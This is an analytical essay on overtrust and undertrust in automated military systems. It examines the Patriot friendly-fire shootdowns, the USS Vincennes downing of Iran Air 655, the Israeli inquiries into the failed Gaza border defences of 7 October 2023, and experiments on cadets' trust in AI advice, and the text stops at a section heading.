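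Israel had noticed the problem two weeks earlier, and on 11 February it gave the Patriot project office data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Because the error grows in proportion to running time, the Army could have used that figure to predict failure at about 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not do this calculation because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for that long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

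The crew could have reset the clock at any time by restarting the computer, but nobody had told them to do so every few hours. The developers knew about the fault but misjudged how crews used the system, and the crews did not know how long they could safely run it. Better communication between them would probably have prevented the deaths, even without a software fix.

### How automatic operation became normal

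John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls an engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard ran almost by itself once someone gave the signal to start. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when a commander would accept almost any risk to stop a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

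When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, because engagements with Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. After the Gulf War, the Army was convinced that Patriot had done very well, though the number of Scuds it destroyed is disputed. Hawley reports that the Army then relied on the automatic mode while training its crews less and staffing them with less experienced people.

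An automatic mode makes most sense against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm a crew that had to approve each shot. In Iraq in 2003 there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so crews needed help telling friend from foe more than they needed speed. The Defense Science Board found in its 2005 review that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software did not suit this mission.

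### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery fired on it under rules that allowed self-defence against such missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. The British inquiry, which Ding (2024) quotes in *Machine Failing*, says they had about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first radar contact and the classification as a missile. Even a minute is little time to find out from another headquarters whose aircraft it is.

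After this, some units put their launchers on standby so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing, giving commanders a second look at each target. This improvised safeguard failed in early April, when interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor, guided by its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

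This is Hawley's account from 2017. According to his 2007 report and most other accounts, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In some accounts, an operator approved the computer's recommendation, which would be automation bias. In Hawley's 2017 account, the tactical director instead either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The full reports of the official boards are classified, so outsiders cannot determine which version is right.

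US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the 2003 war, and two were friendly, which gives the widely quoted figure of 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, although nobody fired a Patriot. The 18% figure is better defined, but it depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriot had engaged 98 real missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 2%. Eleven engagements are also far too few to estimate a long-run rate, which could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 50%. The figure does show that the problem was serious enough to need an explanation.

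The Air Force responded by barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. This made another friendly-fire accident less likely, but Hawley points out that there may be no time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is coming. In his view, the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles for it to engage.

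### What the investigators found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He told Hawley's team that the operators showed "absolute trust in automation". The team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

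The team agreed that the crews had trusted Patriot too much, but put most of the responsibility on others. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. The developers had not fully fixed the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Everyone seems to have assumed that the operators would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody had tested whether they could. The unit culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." An Army board criticised the training as "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to that standard.

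The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement, and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises. It also said it was "puzzled" that a proper fix for the known weakness of the identification equipment had never attracted enough support.

Hawley concluded that a badly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice. An operator's consent is a real check only if he can recognise a bad recommendation, has the information to do so and feels free to refuse. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) similarly argue in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a person controls a firing decision only if it results from conscious problem-solving rather than uncritical agreement with the computer.

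By 2017 Hawley was more pessimistic. He was no longer sure what an "adequately trained" crew would be, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. That weakens the case for training as the main remedy. There is still a good case for using the automatic mode only when missiles are coming in large numbers, and for designing the controls so that at all other times a person must consciously agree to each shot.

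### Which corrections lasted

The Army did make such a design change. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby and requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. The Army also added more oversight to its engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

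The changes to training and staffing were much weaker. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could handle engagements. Friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent in the test. Hawley's team reported that the crews had not learned what they needed to know, yet the request to release the software took little account of these findings.

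Army procedure made this outcome likely. If a test reveals faulty equipment, the programme's manager must produce a plan to fix it, and the evaluator monitors progress. But when the problem is poor training, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, which do not have to reply.

The laboratory later demonstrated a better way to train crews, based on repeated practice on hard cases with expert instructors. Units began to buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more. In 2017 he reported that training was still not much longer and that the Army still moved people on before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Army had corrected its stated belief about Patriot within a few years, but 14 years after the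 shootdowns it had not fully corrected the training and staffing that made crews depend on the computer.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

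| Time (GMT) | What the tapes recorded | What happened in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Aircraft detected 47 nautical miles away, sending identification code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | Climbing through about 6,200 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters; another operator tags the track as an F-14 |
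| 6:51 | About 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; Captain Will Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge |
| 6:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 nautical miles away | Rogers had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
| 6:53 | Above 11,000 feet, still climbing | The tactical information coordinator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54 | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet when hit | Rogers fires two missiles |

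The F-14 report probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. The ship's identification equipment sent out a coded query and accepted replies from a chosen distance. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the equipment did not follow it automatically, so it stayed set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied, and that the weather that day could have carried its signal unusually far.

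The supervisor also checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The ship radioed repeated warnings and received no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the emergency channel. The wording of the warnings also made it hard for a pilot to tell which aircraft the Navy meant.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

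Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew did not recognise this. Fogarty's report does not support the claim that Aegis made this identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not even tell how large an aircraft was. A person gave the airliner its initial label, "unknown-assumed enemy".

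Aegis had accurate data that suggested the aircraft was an airliner. The aircraft was climbing steadily, was inside a civil air route and sent only a type of code that civil aircraft use. But military aircraft could send that type of code too, and the Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft send it and follow civil routes. A person could have concluded from the data that this was probably an airliner, but the computer had not drawn that conclusion, so the crew did not overrule it.

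### Trust, stress and the display

The crew's most serious errors contradicted the data from Aegis, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data. Too much trust in Aegis, which some people blame for the shootdown, therefore explains the crew's actions poorly. It better explains the decision of Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the US task force in the Gulf. Less agreed to the engagement while on another ship, without a usable live data link to check what Rogers told him. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons for agreeing.

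Trust in a machine also played a smaller part aboard the Vincennes. The supervisor accepted a genuine reading from the identification equipment and attached it to the wrong aircraft. After an operator typed "F-14" beside the track, everyone could see this human guess on the large screen next to accurate radar data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that entering the label into the system created a "positive, authoritative identification".

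Another explanation is that the crew rejected correct data under stress. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort evidence that does not fit. The tactical information coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 and reported that it was descending, though his own readout would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence accepted these reports without looking at the readout in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

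Despite that remark, the adviser did not knowingly reject the machine's advice, because he does not seem to have realised that its data contradicted his colleagues. His fault was failing to check, not algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of bias against the automation. The psychological diagnosis is also tentative, because the two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed and had to reconstruct the crew's state of mind from what people said afterwards. Some of those memories were certainly wrong. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one such memory to the airliner's falling wreckage, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

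The third explanation is that the display made it hard for the crew to follow the aircraft's altitude. The four large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. An officer had to look down at a small readout, which showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Seeing that the aircraft was climbing took at least two looks, so Crist overstated the case when he wrote that a quick look would have shown this to the adviser. Still, one look would have shown that the aircraft was much higher than a diving attacker should have been.

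Ding adds that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of the system and recalls screaming at his boss about the indicator. Fogarty suggested that the mistake may have happened because the coordinator read out the shrinking distance and the others heard it as a falling altitude.

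Some researchers also blame a change of track number, the label the system gives each radar contact. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system then gave 4474 to a distant American aircraft. In this account, crew members who asked for 4474 saw that other aircraft descending and thought it was the airliner. Fogarty's timeline offers some support, since it records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 6:52 and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. But that number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, and the coordinator's reports of a descent began only after 6:53:45. The mix-up may have contributed to earlier confusion, but it cannot easily explain the reports that reached Rogers just before he fired.

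The display and the stress probably combined to cause the misreading, since a tired, frightened person is more likely to misread a column of figures than a large arrow pointing up. The design of the equipment also explains the false F-14 report, which came before most of the panic. Too much trust in Aegis explains less of the crew's behavior than either the equipment or the stress.

It is uncertain whether correct information would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still coming straight at the ship, had not answered and was close enough to attack. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent most of that time directing the fight with the gunboats.

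### Army and Navy practice compared

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's preference for decisions made by the computer with the Navy's preference for decisions made by sailors. The comparison is evidence that adding people to the process is not enough, since both services killed people they had not meant to attack. On the Vincennes, a team took part in identifying the airliner, and Rogers himself turned the firing key.

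The comparison is weaker evidence about which policy is safer. It rests on a handful of accidents spread over 15 years, and the two systems were doing different jobs. Kahn and colleagues also illustrate the Navy's scepticism about its equipment with a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained. Its advice is also not especially cautious. Under the manual's rule, if time is short and an aircraft does not give the right identification reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor following that rule could shoot down an airliner without trusting the equipment at all.

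Looking for a remedy after 2003, the Army tested a larger command post in 2006 that, according to Hawley, resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. This may well have been an improvement on two people in a van, since more people can notice more. But the Vincennes had such a centre, and one man's false report still passed from his headset to the captain in under half a minute without anyone checking it.

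### Hindsight and institutional interest

The Army and the Navy judged their officers by different standards. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the evidence was much easier to recognise once everyone knew that the target was an F/A-18. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time", and concluded that firing was the only prudent course. This avoids hindsight, but makes it hard to find fault with anyone whose staff have misinformed him. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on unchecked reports, but Crowe had even that withdrawn.

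The first official account of the Vincennes shootdown was badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists Crowe's early statements that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The tapes showed that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly, and without them Crowe's account might have stood. His account resembles the ship's first reports, so he was probably repeating the crew's mistakes in good faith.

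The Navy also had an expensive system to protect. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that its leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would damage Aegis's reputation. Fogarty called the system's performance excellent and wrote that it had "functioned as designed". A system can function as designed and still be poorly designed, and his recommendations suggest that he knew this. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

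Ding points out that the report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. He argues that the officers who staff such inquiries tend to avoid questioning senior procurement officials. The public version of the report, which has many deletions, also does not address a discrepancy about the ship's location. The Vincennes told the airliner that it was in international waters, but Ding places the ship in Iranian waters.

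The critics also have interests. Ding chose the case to support a theory about software procurement. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, and he says a member of the investigating team later told him his paper had predicted everything that happened. But the paper was not published until 2005, so readers cannot easily check how specific the 1992 warning was. Hawley says his field can predict what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how often. He is more believable because he criticises his own colleagues. His 2007 review found that two decades of Army human-factors assessments of Patriot had never discussed whether operators could supervise the automation.

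A little of the evidence about Aegis was gathered before the shootdown, so it is free of hindsight. Ding describes a GAO report on weapons testing that came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on interviews from September 1987 to March 1988. The report found that crews in Aegis trials could often guess when a test attack was coming and from which direction, partly because other aircraft left the area first.

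## Inquiries into the Gaza border defences of 7 October 2023

The Israeli army's inquiries into the attack of 7 October 2023 had to explain choices that commanders had made over several years, rather than decisions that small crews made in a few minutes, as in the Patriot and Vincennes cases. That morning Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed the Gaza Strip, broke through a border barrier that Israel had completed less than two years earlier. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Before the attack, the army had replaced many of the soldiers on the border with sensors, and Israelis have since argued about how far trust in those sensors caused the disaster.

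### A barrier against tunnels

Hamas fighters used tunnels to enter Israel during the 2014 Gaza war, and two years later Israel decided to build a barrier to stop them. Israel National News' *Israel-Gaza border barrier completed* describes an underground wall with sensors, a fence above ground, a barrier in the sea, radars and command rooms, along 65 km of border. The barrier cost 3.5 billion shekels (about $1.1 billion), most of it spent on the underground section, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*. Lookouts, many of them young women doing their military service, watched camera feeds of the border. Operators could fire remote-controlled machine guns at intruders.

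The fence was the weaker part. Globes reports that its design had proved effective only on the Egyptian border, against illegal migrants. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, told the paper that the planners had in mind an incident in the 2006 Lebanon war, when Hezbollah fighters used a ladder to get over a high fence. He said they had not considered that an enemy might knock the fence down with heavy machinery.

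When Israel completed the barrier in December 2021, Defence Minister Benny Gantz said that it deprived Hamas of "one of the capabilities it tried to develop". This was a fair claim about tunnels, but others promised more. In 2019 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said that the barrier would keep terrorists from entering Israel "on the ground", as DW reported. Eran Ofir, who ran the project, told people living near Gaza that they now had a barrier "both underground and on the surface" that would prevent infiltration "in the best way possible" (The Jerusalem Post's *Israel completes upgraded barrier with the Gaza Strip*). The underground wall gave people good reason to trust the barrier against tunnels, and they extended that trust to the fence, which is the lack of "functional specificity" that Lee and See describe.

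### Fewer soldiers behind the fence

The army delegated the guarding of the border to machines by reducing the number of people who did it, without ever ordering the change. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's own inquiry found that confidence in the barrier had led it to station fewer troops there. Globes adds that the army stopped posting soldiers in the villages near Gaza and replaced some units with cameras and other electronics.

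On the morning of the attack, 671 soldiers were defending the Gaza border, about ten per kilometre. The figure comes from the army's inquiry into its Operations Directorate, as summarised in Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. The inquiry counts four battalions there. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) gives only two, compared with 32 in the West Bank, but it takes its numbers from a magazine essay, so the army's count is probably more reliable.

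The base at Nahal Oz, less than a kilometre from Gaza, housed one of the rooms where lookouts watched the screens. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the base held 162 soldiers that Saturday, about half the weekday number, and that only 91 of them carried weapons. One sentry guarded the whole base. The General Staff had approved smaller weekend garrisons five years earlier so that soldiers could go home, on the assumption that Hamas would attack only on a weekday.

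A thin guard can be sensible if a warning brings reinforcements in time. The army expected its intelligence services to notice preparations for war, and its worst case for an attack without warning was about 70 attackers. About 5,500 people crossed from Gaza that day. The first wave of 1,175 was nearly twice as large as the force guarding the border.

Some officers had doubted that a barrier could hold by itself, for reasons that did not depend on knowing Hamas's plans. Colonel Yehuda Vach wrote in an army journal in 2019 that the fence "creates an illusion" of safety, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure*. A year earlier, Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who later headed the army's centre for military studies, had warned against assuming that the new barrier would be any more immune than earlier ones.

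### How the attackers got through

*The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) and Globes describe how Hamas dealt with each part of the defences. The table combines their accounts with the army's later figures.

| Layer | Purpose | On 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| Underground wall and sensors | Block and detect tunnels | Attackers crossed above ground |
| Fence and sensors | Delay and detect people on foot | Attackers used explosives and bulldozers, and made 114 openings |
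| Cameras | Show lookouts the border | Snipers and small drones disabled some |
| Observation balloons | Provide a second view | All three had been out of order for weeks |
| Remote-controlled guns | Let operators fire from a distance | Drones dropped explosives on some; snipers shot at ammunition boxes |
| Communications towers | Link cameras, guns and headquarters | Drones dropped explosives on the generators |
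| Iron Dome | Shoot down rockets | 1,400 rockets and mortar shells in the first half hour overwhelmed it |

The attackers also used six paragliders and seven boats. Carchidi wrote within three weeks of the attack and relied partly on footage released by Hamas, which showed its successes. His figure of 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes is much higher than the army's later count. Neither he nor Globes establishes how many cameras and guns Hamas disabled. Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) cites a source who said that Hamas's suicide drones did little damage to the defences along the fence. That need not contradict the other accounts, since the drones in Hamas's footage dropped explosives rather than crashing into their targets.

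The army's inquiry into the fall of Paga, an outpost near Nahal Oz, provided better evidence in September 2026. The investigators spent ten months reviewing radio recordings, video and testimony. *IDF probe* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports their finding that Hamas struck the sector's intelligence-gathering systems when the attack began, depriving the defenders of a significant advantage. Eighteen soldiers died in the fighting around Paga and 22 were wounded.

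### When the links failed

Layers of defence are supposed to make up for one another's failures. Suppose a barrier has four layers, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, all four will fail in only one attack in 10,000. But if all four depend on one communications link, and that link has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the whole barrier can fail in one attack in ten. An enemy who has studied the system will target the link, so the real chance of failure is even higher.

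Hamas had used soldiers' social media posts to map the cameras, communications equipment and war room at Nahal Oz, according to JNS's *Internal IDF probe*. The war room was the army's closest command post to Gaza in that sector, yet the army had prepared it only for rocket and mortar fire.

The lookouts at Nahal Oz could still see the fence when the attack began. At 6:31, two minutes after the first rockets, one of them saw a Hamas squad approaching the fence and reported it. At 6:33 another reported the first explosion at the fence, and at 6:38 a third reported a new breach. They tried to ask Paga for mortar fire on the gap, but communication problems and the fighting at Paga prevented it. By 6:42 their officer, Captain Shir Eilat, had put together a picture of where the attackers and the Israeli forces were, and the brigade sent its reserves towards the base. By 7:08 around 40 attackers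 were firing at the base's buildings. Of the 53 soldiers who died there, 16 were lookouts.

At Nahal Oz, the sensors and the people watching them detected the attack, but too few soldiers were nearby to respond. Reports also reached army headquarters in Tel Aviv late and incomplete. The first word of a ground attack from northern Gaza arrived at 6:45, 14 minutes after the lookout's report. At 8:29 headquarters was receiving reports of only 55% of the incidents under way, and at 10:00 of 61%. The Gaza Division, which should have combined these reports, was fighting to defend its own headquarters.

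When the division raised its highest infiltration alert at 6:38, it relied on old assumptions and expected about 70 attackers at four to eight places, roughly the worst case in its plans. The air force had no plan for a mass ground attack, and commanders did not order it to close the border from the air until 9:40.

### Warnings from people

Throughout the summer of 2023, lookouts reported Hamas fighters training to destroy border posts and attacking mock-ups of Israeli tanks. Jones and Pinfold describe three written reports by one lookout, Noa Melman. Senior intelligence officers thought the exercises were meant to keep up the fighters' skills and morale, and one officer at Southern Command dismissed the reports as alarmist.

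Jones and Pinfold think the lookouts' sex and junior rank may have counted against them, but they are cautious about this explanation because officers also dismissed much stronger evidence. More than a year before the attack, military intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass raid, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that Hamas was preparing to carry it out. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her warning a "completely imaginary scenario". According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, when she contacted the division again in late September 2023, he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, which ended on the day of the attack.

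On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza. The head of the Operations Directorate heard of the warning signs at 2:30 a.m. and ordered that two drones be sent to look. One malfunctioned and the other took off too late (Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*). He scheduled a General Staff meeting for 8:30. Nobody told the battalions on the border about the warning signs, in order to protect the intelligence sources.

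Giora Eiland, a retired general, told Globes that officers assessing a possible attack ask only how likely it is. Even if they put the odds at 10%, they should also ask how bad the attack would be and how easily they could prepare. Waking the troops at four in the morning and launching a drone would have taken very little effort. His argument benefits from hindsight, and a commander who did this at every odd signal would soon have tired soldiers who ignored alarms. But one early morning is such a small burden that the precaution would have been reasonable at odds far below 10%.

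### The army investigates itself

The army published its main findings on 27 February 2025. It had carried out 18 inquiries at General Staff level, and it released four core reports, covering its view of Hamas, intelligence, the hours before the attack and the collapse of the Gaza Division. The investigators found that Israel had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war, that nobody had systematically tried to challenge this belief, and that the barrier had created a false sense of security. They blamed no individual. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, published its own findings a few days later. It too concluded that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength, according to Michigan Public (2025).

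Two of the army's conclusions deserve scepticism. One core inquiry found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This may be true of the attack's date, but it is hard to reconcile with the warnings from the lookouts and from Unit 8200. The Operations Directorate's inquiry called the deployment of forces reasonable, partly because nobody had considered a large invasion a realistic threat, but this reasoning took for granted the assumption that most needed examination.

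The inquiries also left gaps. The Operations Directorate's investigators worked without the Shin Bet or the police, and the Nahal Oz team did not examine the lookouts' earlier warnings. In March 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, set up a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, to check the quality of the army's work. It reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed about 80 officials. Bob reports in *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* that five of them needed to be done again.

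The Turgeman committee presented its findings in November 2025. Israel National News lists the six main causes that it identified:

- a mistaken concept of the threat from Hamas
- a failure of intelligence to understand the threat and give warning
- neglect of the "Jericho Wall" plan
- a flawed organisational and operational culture
- a lasting gap between the threats the army defined and the forces it prepared for them
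- poor decisions and deployments on the night of the attack

The committee said that the army had not lacked information, and that good intelligence, properly analysed, could have led to an alert. It also confirmed that the lookouts had seen signs of enemy activity well before the war. However, its remit excluded the government and the other security services, and the army has published only a small part of its findings, according to Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity*.

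Zamir then gave another retired general, Roni Numa, two months to find out how the army had handled "Jericho Wall". Numa was still investigating in July 2026. That month, according to Israel National News, he told a museum audience that he had been "very shocked" to learn that serious people in the intelligence units had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners who understood the culture. His remark is evidence of a false belief about what the software could do, because transcribing a conversation is a different task from judging what the speakers mean. He did not say how many listeners the army had replaced, or whether it missed any warning as a result.

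The Paga inquiry found that the troops had never drilled for a large-scale raid, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF probe* adds that they had no drill for any raid on the outpost. Yet the Nahal Oz investigators reported that a brigade exercise four months before the attack had included a raid on Paga by a Hamas platoon. The exercise may not have involved the soldiers at the outpost, or one of the investigating teams may have been wrong.

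No independent state commission had examined the government's role by the time the Turgeman committee reported. Netanyahu had said that he would answer hard questions after the war. Zamir called for an external inquiry into both the political and military leadership, like the one that followed the 1973 Yom Kippur War.

### What the army changed

The Nahal Oz investigators recommended that every outpost keep a minimum number of soldiers at all times and that several units no longer share one base. *Israeli Army Restricts Soldiers' Social Media Use After Deadly Base Attack* (Benson, 2025) reports that the army also banned photography inside its bases and restricted soldiers' use of social media. After the Turgeman review, Zamir ordered work to strengthen intelligence, ground forces and officer training. He dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others in November 2025.

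The Turgeman committee wanted the army to prepare for surprise war and to make early warning the top priority in its intelligence reforms. Better warning is worth having, but a minimum garrison gives the border some protection even if warning fails again, so the Nahal Oz recommendation answers the failure more directly. The orders Zamir announced set priorities but gave no troop numbers for the border, so outsiders cannot tell from them how far the army has reversed the earlier cuts. The war also moved much of the fighting into Gaza, which makes comparison with the old garrison difficult.

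### Technology or strategy

Many commentators blame technology more than the inquiries do. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) quotes Yossi Yehoshua, an Israeli military correspondent, who wrote that the country's leaders had become "addicted" to intelligence from sophisticated technology. Two former senior officers told the Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded Unit 8200's "culture of warning". New Lines Magazine calls the barrier a vanity project. The army's inquiry supports part of this case, since it found that confidence in the barrier led to troop cuts. But the Turgeman committee did not include technology among the six causes it published.

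Carchidi argues that the technology did not fail. In his view, each system could still do what its designers intended, but Hamas went around them, so the fault lay in human strategy. This overstates how well the equipment worked, given the three broken balloons and reports in Globes that Israel's defences against drones did not work that morning. His argument also weakens the technological explanation less than he suggests. Even if the fence worked as designed, leaders overrated it if they expected more from it than its design allowed. *October 7 failure*, by Rimer, likewise blames human misuse of technology. Rimer is a former security official who now works as an AI and security consultant, so he has an interest in defending the tools.

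The main rival explanation is that Israel misjudged what Hamas wanted. Jones and Pinfold trace this to political priorities. Netanyahu's governments preferred to contain Hamas and let it keep ruling Gaza, and intelligence assessments that supported this policy met little challenge. On this account, officers would have explained away a warning from any source, and they did explain away a captured plan, the lookouts' reports and a colleague's emails.

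The neglect of the equipment also fits this explanation well, because it suggests that the people responsible did not expect to need a warning. An army that put all its trust in sensors would hardly have left its observation balloons broken until after the holidays. Unit 8200 had also stopped listening to Hamas's tactical radios about a year before the attack.

The misjudgment of Hamas only partly explains the fall of the Nahal Oz base. Lookouts there saw the attack coming at 6:31, though nobody had predicted it. Whatever the generals believed about Hamas's plans, the base would have had a better chance with a full garrison, loaded machine guns on the towers and tank crews on standby. It might still have fallen, since about 250 attackers were inside it at the peak. The guard was so thin partly because of trust in the barrier, but also because of the demand for troops in the West Bank and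 the policy of weekend leave.

The two mistakes probably also reinforced each other. Ortal argued that Iron Dome and the barrier made it easier for Israel's leaders to tolerate a hostile Hamas next door, which gave Hamas time to build up its forces. If he is right, the technology's successes against rockets and tunnels helped prolong the mistaken strategy. The published inquiries do not include figures for how many soldiers left the border because of the barrier and how many left for other reasons, so nobody outside the army can yet tell which mistake did more harm.

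## Experiments and surveys on trust in machine advice

The inquiries into 7 October could not separate trust in the barrier from the other reasons so few troops were guarding the area behind it. Experiments can isolate trust in a machine's advice. Recent ones with American and Australian cadets and Israeli military personnel found less blind trust than the Patriot shootdowns might suggest.

### Identifying aircraft at West Point

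In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. The researchers compared those 236 with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. For the first five of these, they could see enough of the aircraft to check their answer against a guide. For the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

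After each answer, a "team member" usually offered advice, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. Participants read that this adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

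Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds to measure mistakes, since participants could check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was right, the two groups failed to follow it about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. The researchers concluded that cadets were better at resisting bad advice but no more willing to accept good advice.

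### What the percentages count

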